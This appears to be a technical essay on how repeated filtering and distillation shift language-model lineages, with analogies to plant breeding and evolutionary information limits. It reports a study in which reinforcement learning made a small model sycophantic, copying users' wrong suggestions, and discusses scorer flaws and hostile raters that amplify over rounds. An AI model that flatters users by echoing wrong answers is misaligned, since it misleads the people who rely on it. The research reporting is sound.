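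Samples can also tie because the scorer is too coarse. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026) describes training in which one model writes summaries of the state of a game for another model to use. The first model produced six candidates at each decision point. When candidates were scored by the final result of the game, all six tied at 76% of the decision points, so the filter had no basis for choosing between them. Other scorers estimated a candidate's value over horizons of 1, 4 and 12, and training on the best of six raised the success rate from 2.2% to 4.4%, 6.7% and 13.3% respectively. The nominal strength of selection was the same each time, because there were always six candidates.

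The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning methods that compare responses to the same prompt. *RELAY* (2026) notes that a poor response receives no correction if all the responses to its prompt score equally poorly. It therefore adds a separate training signal for responses that score below a cut-off.

#### Transmission and the breeder's equation

Breeders describe the step from selected parents to offspring with the breeder's equation:

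R = h² · S

S is the selection differential, R is the response in the next generation, and h² is the heritability, the share of the differential that the offspring inherit. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* writes S as the selection intensity times the standard deviation of the trait before selection, and divides the response by the length of a breeding cycle to get the gain per year.

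In a lineage of models, transmission takes the place of heritability. If it is 100%, the trained model matches the filtered outputs it was trained on. Similarly, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) states that one round of distilling best-of-n can make a model only as good as best-of-n applied to the original. Transmission is often below 100%, and unlike heritability it depends on choices such as the number of examples, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

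Breeding experiments can measure heritability. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* estimates it in thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study, by dividing R by S. R is the difference between the selected population and an unselected control population in the same generation, and S is the difference between the chosen parents and their whole population. Over ten generations, the estimate is the slope of cumulative R against cumulative S.

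The equivalent control for a language model is a second model trained on randomly chosen outputs for the same prompts. Without it, a developer might credit the filter with changes that any further training on the model's own outputs would have caused. Transmission can also differ between filtered prompts and others, so a single figure may not describe it.

#### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a model to be more candid about uncertainty in its medical answers. Readers rate candour from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points across all the model's answers. Best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations, which suggests a rise of 17.7 points.

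But much of the variation comes from the prompts, because some questions call for more caution than others. Among answers to the same question, the standard deviation is only 6 points, so even a perfect scorer would raise candour by only 10.6 points. The real scorer has a correlation of 0.5 with readers' ratings, which reduces the selection differential to 5.3 points. If transmission is 60%, the next model's medical answers are 3.2 points more candid. If only 20% of the differential carries over to legal questions, its legal answers gain about 1.1 points, assuming the ratings are comparable.

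The three losses multiply, so improving any one of them increases the gain proportionally. Raising n from 16 to 1,000 would increase the gain on medical questions from 3.2 to 5.8 points, but would take more than 60 times as many draws. Improving the scorer's correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the gain to 5.7 points with the original 16 draws.

### Tracking traits during reinforcement learning

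The Price equation also applies to reinforcement learning, where an output's weight is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer used it in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) to follow traits that a reward doesn't target. They call such a trait a hitchhiker if it spreads or declines because of its association with rewarded outputs.

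The first simulation had 512 prompts, with 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the actions. A separate yes/no trait had no effect on the reward but was correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when this correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

Their main test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In five conditions, each prompt included a suggestion from the user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition, the control, had no suggestions. Each condition had three runs, for a total of 18. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

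Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy on 512 other questions, showing the model each question with two different wrong suggestions. They calculated how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user suggested the other one. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores suggestions and 1 for a model that always copies them.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, followed almost no wrong ones. In a four-option test, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so copying it brought no advantage.

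To calculate the selection term, the researchers took responses from the model before each update and measured how much the update changed the probability of each one. The sum of the covariances over all 100 updates differed from the directly measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition. The transmission term was zero by definition, because the same text always has the same trait. If the model learns imperfectly, that appears in the changes in probability.

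This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equation is an identity and the two numbers had to agree apart from sampling error. The experiment does show that about a thousand responses per version of the prompt are enough to estimate the terms in a small model. Estimating them also requires the updated model, so the equation can explain a change afterwards but can't forecast it. Sycophancy rose because copying the user was a good way to earn rewards when the user's suggestions were usually right. The trait in the simulation, by contrast, was only associated with success.

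In a further experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school maths problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 traits inside the model. These traits were features, which are patterns of activity that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts. Before training, five features correlated positively with correct answers, five negatively and five hardly at all. The researchers trained only the layers above the features, so that a given text always activated them in the same way. The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, but accuracy kept rising after that. Across updates, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

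When the researchers trained all the layers, the same text could produce different activity after an update, so the transmission term was no longer zero. Its average size was 55% of the average observed change for features with a positive correlation and 2% for features with a negative correlation. For one feature, the selection and transmission terms had opposite signs. Over the first three updates, selection raised the feature by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so it declined even though outputs containing it were becoming more common. Fresh samples confirmed the signs in all three runs. A developer who measured only the total change would have concluded that training selected against this feature.

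### Forecasting the response before training

To forecast a change, we need to estimate the weights before the update. After one small step of reinforcement learning, an output's weight is roughly 1 plus a constant times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average for its prompt. The change in a trait is then proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward among responses to the same prompt. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this approximation holds over hundreds of steps.

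The researchers studied a common situation in which a developer modifies a reward model and wants to know how the language model's behaviour will change. Their language model had 1.7 billion parameters and had already learned to produce many headings and lists because its reward model scored them highly. They made eight new versions of the reward model, each with a different combination of higher and lower scores for four features: headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. A ninth version, the placebo, went through the same retraining with no intended change. They ran all nine from six starting models for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs.

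Before these runs, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored them with the old and new reward models. Their forecast for each feature was that feature's covariance with the difference between the two scores. They compared this with a simpler forecast, for which they deleted the feature from responses, measured how much the score fell, and used the change in that drop from the old reward model to the new one.

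The covariance forecast gave the right direction for all 20 changes whose predicted sign was the same for every starting model. It explained 82% of the changes in headings, list markers and length, compared with 50% for the forecast based on the reward for each feature separately. Most of the difference came from length, where the figures were 84% and 7%. Responses with more headings also tend to be longer, so a reward model that favours headings also favours length indirectly. Only the covariance forecast includes this effect.

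The researchers fitted one multiplier per feature after the runs, so the 82% reflects only how well the forecast matched the direction and relative size of the changes. They also left out two of the eight versions, under a rule set in advance, because responses grew longer until 30% to 48% of responses hit the length limit. In a stricter test, they used three ordinary replacements for the reward model and kept the multipliers from the earlier runs. The forecast then explained 66% of the changes and gave the right direction in all seven cases where its sign was consistent.

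Wang and colleagues also forecast the gap between the reward model's score and the scores of two stronger reward models, which they used as a measure of true quality. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six remaining versions almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so the versions that looked best early on were among the worst. The ranking of the three ordinary replacements didn't reverse.

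The researchers linked the reversal to how far the models had moved from their starting points, although they did this analysis after seeing the results. Models moved furthest when the new reward model gave headings lower scores, and their use of headings fell by two to three times the forecast amount. In a later experiment with a similar cut, the researchers measured the covariance again after 400 steps. The covariance had doubled under a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, but under a weaker penalty it had changed sign, so the reward model meant to discourage formatting now encouraged it.

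These results come from one small language model and features that simple rules can detect, but the changing covariance matters for any lineage. Each round of filtering changes the outputs from which the next round selects, so a developer can't assume that a trait associated with the score in the founder will still be associated with it several models later.

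## How selection adds up over many rounds

If every model in a lineage copies the filtered distribution exactly and the scorer never changes, T rounds of best-of-n have the same effect as one round of best-of-n^T on the first model's outputs. Five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024, but take 20 samples per prompt instead of 1,024.

### Why the draws multiply

The proof uses the same ranks as the single-round formula, with u as an output's rank among the founder's outputs. The best of n founder outputs ranks below u with probability uⁿ. If the second model copies the winners exactly, each of its outputs also ranks below u with probability uⁿ. The second round keeps the best of n such outputs. This winner ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability (uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²). After T rounds the probability is u^(n^T), which is the formula for a single round of best-of-n^T.

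A knockout tournament works the same way. If 16 players compete in groups of four and the group winners play a final, the champion is the best of all 16, provided the better player always wins.

The table follows five rounds of best-of-4 when the founder's scores are normally distributed. Scores are in standard deviations of the founder's outputs.

| Round | Equivalent filter on the founder | Bits from the founder | Average score | Gain in this round | Spread after this round |
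|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 2.65 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 4.58 | 2.34 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 6.56 | 2.83 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 8.56 | 3.25 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Each model is 0.92 bits from its predecessor. Five such shifts sum to only 4.59 bits, but the last model is 8.56 bits from the founder because the two figures average over different outputs. For any single output, the selection weights from successive rounds multiply, so their logarithms add. The 0.92 bits for the first round is an average over that round's winners, many of which had mediocre ranks and low weights. But nearly all of the fifth model's outputs rank close to the top among the founder's, so they had almost the maximum weight of 4, or 2 bits, in the early rounds. Averaged over the fifth model's outputs, the five rounds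 contribute, in order, 2.00, 1.98, 1.93, 1.73 and 0.92 bits, which sum to 8.56.

Adding up the shifts between successive models would therefore underestimate the distance from the founder by almost half. With threshold filtering, the shifts add up to the full distance because every survivor has the same weight. Keeping the top quarter five times leaves the top 1/1,024, which is exactly 10 bits from the founder, the sum of five 2-bit shifts.

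The average score rises by 3.25 standard deviations over the five rounds. Five selections from the founder's spread of scores would each gain 1.03, or 5.1 in total, but each round after the first starts from a narrower spread. The second model's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.70, so choosing the best of four gains 0.74. This is slightly more than 1.03 × 0.70 because the scores are no longer quite normal and have a longer upper tail. Gaining the full 5.1 would require training to restore the founder's spread after every round. It would also require a shift of about 19 bits, by the √(2·KL) ceiling.

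Scorer errors accumulate too. Suppose 0.1% of the founder's outputs contain a flaw, and the scorer always ranks flawed outputs above all others. One round of best-of-4 raises the share of flawed outputs to 0.4%, which a developer might not notice. The next four rounds raise it to 1.6%, 6.2%, 23% and 64%. A small n therefore gives little protection against a bad scorer over many rounds.

### Copying the winners in practice

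The simplest way to distill best-of-n is to train the model on the winners. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2025) points out that this minimises the KL divergence between best-of-n and the model, averaged over the winners. This divergence heavily penalises the model for giving a low probability to something best-of-n often produces, so the model tends to spread its probability too widely. The reverse divergence is averaged over the model's own outputs and penalises those that best-of-n would rarely select, which can make the model concentrate on too few answers. The paper's method, developed at Google DeepMind, uses a weighted sum of both divergences.

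The reverse divergence requires an estimate of each output's rank, which BOND gets by drawing a few outputs from the reference model and counting how many score no higher than that output. In the first experiments, the researchers trained a T5 model to summarise news articles, with 16 draws per prompt. Weighting the two divergences equally brought the model close to best-of-n on both measures, while training on winners alone produced lower-ranked summaries.

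The researchers then compared a single round with repeated rounds. With one fixed reference model, the score levelled off for n = 4, 8 and 16, sooner for smaller n. When they replaced the reference model with the current model every 1,000 steps, the score kept rising even with n = 2. At a given distance from the founder, repeated rounds scored essentially the same as single rounds with a larger n, as the n^T result predicts.

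Their final version, J-BOND, repeatedly distills best-of-2. For each prompt, it draws one output from the current model and two from the reference model. The current model's output receives a penalty if it scores below both others. The reference model's parameters are a moving average of the current model's, so there are no separate rounds. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher scores for the same KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths. The divergence grew steadily during training, much as the table's third column does after the first round.

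In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, vBoN, that uses only the reverse divergence. They tested it on a small GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, with a scorer that rates positive reviews higher, and compared four training methods at many settings. Of the runs that no other run beat on both win rate and distance from the reference model, half used vBoN, 42% used a method that learns from pairs of outputs, and 4% used reinforcement learning. Best-of-n did better than any trained model, and training on the winners alone gave a poor balance between score and distance.

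In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts with n = 100, Amini and colleagues report scores for one post. The reference model's summary scored 3.08, the one from reinforcement learning 4.59, the one from vBoN 6.79 and the best-of-100 summary 9.18. For this post, vBoN achieved 61% of the gain from filtering. One post is too few to estimate transmission, but vBoN also came closer to best-of-n than the other trained models did across the test posts, though it remained below it.

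Losses of this kind also compound. If each round of best-of-4 moves the next model only as far as best-of-2 would, five rounds reach best-of-32 instead of best-of-1,024. The equivalent number of draws falls by a factor of 32, but the gain in score falls only from 3.25 standard deviations to 2.07. A model that concentrates its probability too much reduces every later gain because it leaves less variation to select from, whereas spreading probability too widely preserves that variation.

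Some developers avoid the loss by continuing to use best-of-n for every answer. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes methods that train the model to improve the selected output, even if the average output doesn't improve.

### Choices that follow preferences only loosely

People often do the filtering. Some image generators show a user four pictures and enlarge the one the user picks, and the enlarged pictures have ended up in public datasets. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on such choices.

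In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. This is soft best-of-n with a temperature of 1. The selection weight of an output y is

w(y) = average of K·e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + the sum of e^r over the K−1 other outputs)

where the average runs over random draws of the others. The fraction is always below K because the denominator is larger than e^r(y). One round can therefore never make an output K times as likely, and t rounds can never make it K^t times as likely.

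Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

(K−1)/K · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward the founder can reach. The gain depends on the remaining variance because selection needs differences to act on. When K is very large, the weight becomes e^r divided by its average, and the gain is exactly the variance of e^r divided by its average.

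For example, suppose half the founder's outputs have e^r = 2 and the other half have e^r = 1. With very large K, each round doubles the odds of the better kind, so its share rises from 50% to 67%, then to 80%, 89% and 94%. The average of e^r rises by 0.17 in the first round, then by 0.13, 0.09 and 0.05. The variance approaches zero and the lineage stops changing.

The lineage converges on the highest-reward outputs the founder can produce, and their relative probabilities stay the same as in the founder. If three answers tie for the top score and the founder gives them probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1%, the final model gives them 50%, 33% and 17%. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated strict best-of-n has the same limit.

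Ferbach and colleagues also connect these rounds to reinforcement learning. A common form of reward training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the founder. The best solution is the tilted distribution with temperature β, which multiplies the founder's probabilities by e^(r/β). With very large K, each round of choices multiplies the probabilities by e^r, so t rounds multiply them by e^(t·r), which is the solution for β = 1/t. Each round therefore weakens the effective penalty, with β falling from 1 after the first round to 1/2 after the second and 1/10 after the tenth.

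Under strict best-of-n, the penalty weakens much faster. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is the solution to reward training when the reward is the logarithm of an output's rank and the penalty's weight, β, is 1/(n−1). Five rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-1,024, so they reduce β from 1/3 to 1/1,023.

The experiments used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the researchers generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, nearly all the pictures became aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions became increasingly unequal, although the reward was not designed to favour any class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and repeated selection amplified the difference.

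### A floor from founder data

Many developers mix other data into each round. If a fixed share s comes from the founder's unfiltered outputs and the new model copies the mixture exactly, then

p_new(y) = s · p_founder(y) + (1−s) · p_filtered(y)

The second term can't be negative, so no output's probability can fall below s times its probability in the founder. The same is true of any behaviour, since its share is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that show it. With 20% founder data, no behaviour's share can fall below a fifth of its share in the founder, whatever the scorer, the value of n or the number of rounds.

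The floor applies to faults as well as good behaviour. Without founder data, one round of best-of-2 can cut a detectable fault from 1% of outputs to 0.01%. With 20% founder data, the rate can never fall below 0.2% unless the developer also removes the fault from the founder data.

A rare behaviour can still become common. In the earlier example, five rounds of best-of-4 raised a flaw from 0.1% to 64%. With 20% founder data in every round, the flaw reaches 29% after five rounds and almost 80% after eight. It can't go above 80.02%, because 99.9% of the founder data lacks the flaw, which keeps at least 19.98% of each round's data free of it.

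Limiting the total shift takes much more founder data. Each round multiplies an output's weight relative to the founder by at most (1−s)·K, then adds a constant from the founder data. If (1−s)·K is below 1, the weights stay bounded over any number of rounds. This requires more than 50% founder data for K = 2 and more than 75% for K = 4. Ferbach and colleagues use this argument to limit the KL divergence from the founder. With K = 2 and two-thirds founder data, the shift never exceeds 1 bit.

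The floor on an output's probability holds only if founder data is mixed into the training data. Yang and colleagues study a version that instead multiplies powers of the founder's and the filtered model's probabilities. Suppose an output has a probability of 1% in the founder and one in a trillion after filtering. A mixture with 20% founder data keeps the probability at 0.2%, while a weighted product with an exponent of 0.2 on the founder's probability gives one in ten billion before rescaling.

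### Hostile raters, interacting models and changing preferences

The original analysis assumes one model and users who share a fixed preference. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows raters to differ from one another and choose inconsistently. The average of e^r still rises, and with very large K the lineage still settles when each round includes reference data.

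Hostile raters do more harm than careless ones. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. The change in the average of e^r is then the sum of a gain from honest users, proportional to the variance of e^r, and a term from hostile users, proportional to the covariance between the two groups' values of e^r. The model still improves if the covariance is positive, but improvement is no longer guaranteed if it is negative. Wei and Zhang find that adding real data isn't enough to restore the guarantee.

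Suppose that some raters in the earlier example with two kinds of output are hostile and have exactly the opposite preference, so that for them e^r is 2 for the worse kind and 1 for the better. With very large K, the better kind still takes over completely if fewer than a third of the raters are hostile. With 40% hostile raters, the lineage settles at 80% better outputs, and with 50% it stays at the founder's even split.

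*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies two filters in sequence, with a model's owner choosing first and the public second. If they share any favourite outputs, only those survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive and the public's preferences only decide among them. This second result depends on each new model copying the owner's selection. If each round instead started from what the public kept, and both chose from very large sets, the two filters' weights would multiply. Their order then wouldn't matter, and the outputs with the highest combined reward would survive.

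Models also train on each other's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two such models stabilize if each uses enough real data. But more human filtering of one model can make the other worse. In a simulation with 24 parameters per model, extra filtering improved the first model by its own users' standards. It also improved the second when the models influenced each other weakly, but harmed it when the influence was strong.

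Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which filtering for a wanted trait ends up reducing it. Filtering raises the trait by one unit and lowers a second trait by one. The other model's response to the drop in the second trait then lowers the wanted trait by 1.5 units, for a net change of −0.5. The example is less convincing than the simulation, because its feedback is so strong that repeated training would move the models away from the balance point.

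Users may also come to like what a model shows them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' preferences move slightly towards the model's average output after every round. Without reference data, whichever kind of output has a large enough initial advantage takes over. About 10% of an image generator's pictures were aeroplanes at the start, but after 20 rounds with users who initially preferred aeroplanes, more than 95% were. With users who initially preferred cats, the same generator came to produce mostly cats. When 90% of the training data came from the original pictures, both lineages continued to produce each kind of picture in nearly equal proportions.

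In another of their experiments, half of each round's training data came from original pictures with 10% in each class, so no class should have fallen below a floor of 5% if the model copied its data exactly. Real training doesn't copy exactly, but the four classes that Wei and colleagues wanted to protect were all above the floor after 20 rounds, at between 5.9% and 7.7% each.

### The founder's ceiling and how to raise it

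Exact copying only changes the probabilities of outputs that the founder could already produce. So for each prompt, no later model can produce a better output than the founder's best, however many rounds follow.

Assuming exact copying, 15 rounds of best-of-4 would raise the probability of a prompt's best output from one in a billion to 66%, using 60 samples per prompt. But a developer with 10,000 prompts draws only 40,000 outputs in the first round, and would almost certainly see no example of a behaviour that rare. The training data would then contain nothing to make the behaviour more common, so the assumption fails for very rare outputs, which have the highest ceiling. Unless the model can learn the behaviour indirectly from other examples, the practical ceiling depends on which behaviours appear in the samples.

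Lineages can also stop improving earlier. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own solutions for five rounds and tested it on medical exam questions. With two established methods, STaR and ReST-EM, accuracy first rose and then fell, possibly because the model trained too heavily on questions that were already easy for it. A method that collected more solutions to hard questions improved the model in all five rounds, but by less each time.

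Repeated rounds can look more effective than they are if the dataset grows each round. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) controlled for this by replacing all the training data in every round and keeping one solution per question. The models still improved, so the gains did not depend on accumulating more examples.

New prompts can raise the ceiling because each prompt has its own distribution of outputs. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) analyses lineages that start with easy questions and move on to harder ones. It proves a lower bound on the next model's performance, which rises with the number of questions and the number of answers drawn for each. Outside data raises the ceiling more directly by adding answers that the founder would almost never give. Mutation is a comparable source of new variation in biological populations.

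Skills that generalise can raise the success rate on a hard problem without any outside answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the founder gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, so the developer has almost no chance of finding a correct solution to filter for. But the developer can filter answers to simpler problems that need only one of these steps. If training on those answers raises the success rate to 90% per step, and the skill carries over to the full problem, the model solves it about 35% of the time.

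*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) measured how far such skills carry over in programming. The researchers trained a model for three rounds on its own filtered programs, then tested it on 25 tasks from four families kept out of training. The share of programs that passed the check rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. The first round added 4.9 percentage points, and the next two added the rest. With 32 attempts at each task, the model solved 84% of the tasks before the three rounds and all of them afterwards.

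A shift of 0.57 bits per prompt would in principle be enough for that rise in the pass rate. None of the improvement on the test tasks came from filtering outputs for those tasks, so all of it depended on generalisation. On the four tasks that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, it would have needed 25 to 35 draws to match one draw from the trained model. This suggests that training made rare successes common, but does not show that the trained model learned anything the original could never have produced.

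## Limits on selection measured in breeding and in evolution

Most published experiments on model lineages have run for 20 rounds or fewer. Breeders at the University of Illinois have selected maize for more than 100 generations, and evolutionary biologists have calculated since the 1950s how fast selection can change a population. Both the breeding records and the calculations can be converted into bits.

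### Haldane's cost of selection

In "The Cost of Natural Selection", a 1957 paper reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for selection to replace one variant of a gene with another. He started from the fact, well known to breeders, that nobody can select strongly for many traits at once. After smoke had blackened the trees in industrial England, birds ate so many pale peppered moths that the pale type's frequency could halve in a day. If ten other independent traits had been selected as strongly, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out.

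Slower selection spreads the deaths over many generations but hardly changes their total. Take a species with one copy of each gene, in which a share p₀ carries the better variant. Suppose that in one generation a fraction d of the population dies from carrying the worse one. The better variant's frequency then rises from p to p/(1−d), so over the whole process the factors 1/(1−d) must multiply to 1/p₀. When d is small, the logarithm of 1/(1−d) is close to d, which gives

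total of d over all generations ≈ log(1/p₀)

If 0.01% of the population carries the better variant at the start, the deaths add up to 9.2 times the size of the population. A filter likewise needs a shift of 9.2 nats to make a behaviour universal when 0.01% of outputs show it. Very strong selection lowers the total number of deaths. If every carrier of the worse variant dies at once, the deaths come to just under the size of the population, but only one individual in 10,000 is left.

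In species with two copies of each gene, the selective deaths needed to replace one gene variant with another usually total 10 to 100 times the population size, and Haldane took 30 times as typical. At that figure, one replacement every 300 generations, which he thought plausible, lowers a species' fitness by about 10%. One every 7.5 generations would lower it to 2% of the optimum, which few species could survive.

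The calculation treats genes as independent and assumes that the better variant starts out rare because it was harmful before the environment changed. Kimura and Crow's *Natural selection and gene substitution* reports an objection from the mathematician William Feller, who argued that Haldane ignored changes in population size and that the true cost may be much lower.

### From deaths to bits

Kimura showed in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) that a population gains information in proportion to the growth it forgoes during selection. Suppose one bacterium in 1,024 carries a variant that eventually takes over. If every bacterium had carried it from the start, the population would have 1,024 times as many descendants by then. The population therefore loses ten doublings of growth, which corresponds to the 10 bits of selection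 needed to make the variant universal.

Kimura put the typical loss at 0.199 nats per generation, or 0.29 bits. At that rate, animals have accumulated about 100 million bits, or 12 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that the link between this loss and information holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes.

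In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates a 1995 limit on how fast a species can gain information, which he believes covers sexual species too. He counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and its descendants all have blue eyes, the species has gained 1 bit. If each pair has N offspring on average, the long-run gain across all traits combined is below about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. A summary on the forum LessWrong gives the example of two parents with 16 children, two of whom survive, where the limit is 3 bits.

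Worden concedes that his proof isn't rigorous. The limit also applies only to long-run averages. If a lineage of moles had lost its eyes but kept the genetic instructions for making them, it could regain its eyes within a few generations, far faster than the limit allows.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model with a much higher limit for sexual species. A genome in this model is a string of G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of the population breeds, which at first raises average fitness by on the order of √G sites. Without recombination, selection soon uses up the differences between individuals, and the gain falls to about 1 bit per generation. Recombination restores those differences, so the larger gains continue. For a genome of 100 million sites, they could reach 10,000 bits per generation.

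Worden replies that fitness doesn't add up in this way, because a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme in it fails. This objection is strong for complex organs such as eyes, but weaker for traits like the oil content of maize, where many genes each have a small effect.

### Regret instead of cost

Critics of Haldane and Kimura have pointed out that a population that adapts is better off than one that doesn't. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) quote the biologist Joseph Felsenstein's remark that natural selection is "less efficient than divine intervention" and explain that the cost of selection is relative to a population that is already adapted.

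Researchers tested Kimura's model on laboratory populations of *E. coli* with mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. The results were inconsistent with the model, so the researchers looked for a measure of lost growth that also works when conditions vary. They chose regret, a quantity from learning theory. Regret is how far the evolving population falls behind a reference population that lives through the same environments with a fixed mix of types.

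Suppose type A doubles in dry years and stays level in wet ones, while type B does the reverse. A population with equal numbers of each grows 1.5-fold in a dry year and 1.33-fold in the wet year that follows. It has then doubled and returned to an even mix, so it has gained no information. A population that consisted of the better type each year would have quadrupled, growing 1 bit more than the original population. No mix with the same proportions in both years could have quadrupled. The best such mix, half A and half B, would have grown 2.25-fold, so the regret relative to it is 0.17 bits.

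McGee and colleagues prove that information gain can't exceed regret, even if the environment changes arbitrarily or a type's success depends on how common it is. The argument is short for asexual types whose growth doesn't depend on their frequency, if the reference population has the same mix as the final one:

- A type's selection weight over the whole period is its own growth divided by the population's growth. The information gained is the average logarithm of this weight in the final population, which is the same KL divergence as for a filter.
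- In each generation the reference population grows by the average of its types' growth factors, and the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. Its lead over the real population is therefore at least the information gained.

The bound also held in the experiments. A lineage of models can waste selection just as the two-type population does. If a developer changes the scorer between rounds, the second round may undo part of the first, leaving the last model closer to the founder than the bits of selection applied would suggest.

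### Chance in finite populations

In a finite population, variants also spread or disappear by luck. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, therefore measure information as the KL divergence between what evolves under selection and what would evolve without it. They prove that the gain per generation is at most

k · N · C

where N is the population size and C is the KL divergence between picking a parent with selection and picking one at random. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction with selection on both parents. The limit for a filtered dataset has the same form, since it is the average shift per prompt times the number of prompts.

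Kimura's and Worden's limits are much stricter because they correspond to the strongest possible selection. Suppose one individual in 100 carries a better variant. If only that individual breeds, the whole next generation carries the variant, and the gain and the cost C are both 6.64 bits. Very weak selection barely changes the odds that the variant will eventually take over, but it can gain up to 100 bits per unit of C.

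Weak selection on many genes can have a large combined effect. In a simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each, selection amounting to 0.0012 bits per generation maintained 88 bits of information, although each gene held less than 0.1 bits. Watkins, who analyses selective breeding as a communication channel, likewise finds that sexual species can hold the most information when their genomes are very long and selection only weakly determines each element. Hledík and colleagues warn breeders that, beyond some point, stricter selection raises the immediate response but lowers the long-term one, because it removes genetic diversity.

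### Maize since 1896

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize from a variety called Burr's White. As Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, recounts, the experiment had four strains, for high or low oil and high or low protein in the kernel. The breeders kept about one ear in five, most recently 12 out of 60. That is threshold filtering at 2.32 bits per generation. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives these results for 100 generations:

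| Strain | At the start | After 100 generations | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4–6% | 20% | Continuing |
| Low oil | 4–6% | 1% | Stopped |
| High protein | 8–12% | 32% | Continuing |
| Low protein | 8–12% | 4% | Stopped |

The low strains made no progress after generation 76. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes this to the limits of measurement in the case of oil and to physiology in the case of protein. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* says the low-protein strain is presumably at the minimum protein content for viable seed.

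The high-oil strain gained more oil than selection among the founder plants alone could have produced. In field trials it reached 22.4% oil at generation 100, up from 4.7% in the founders. Dudley's figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.41 percentage points in the original population, so the rise was about 43 standard deviations. Keeping the top fifth 100 times amounts to 232 bits of selection. If oil content in the founders followed a normal distribution, 232 bits of selection that only changed the proportions of founder plants could raise the average by at most 18 standard deviations.

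Recombination probably accounts for much of the difference. Dudley estimates that about 69 genes separate the two oil strains and that the favourable variants had a frequency of about 20% in the founders. At that frequency, about one pollen grain in 10⁴⁸ would carry all 69 favourable variants, but recombination can bring them together over many generations. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the divergence in oil, each contributing no more than 2%.

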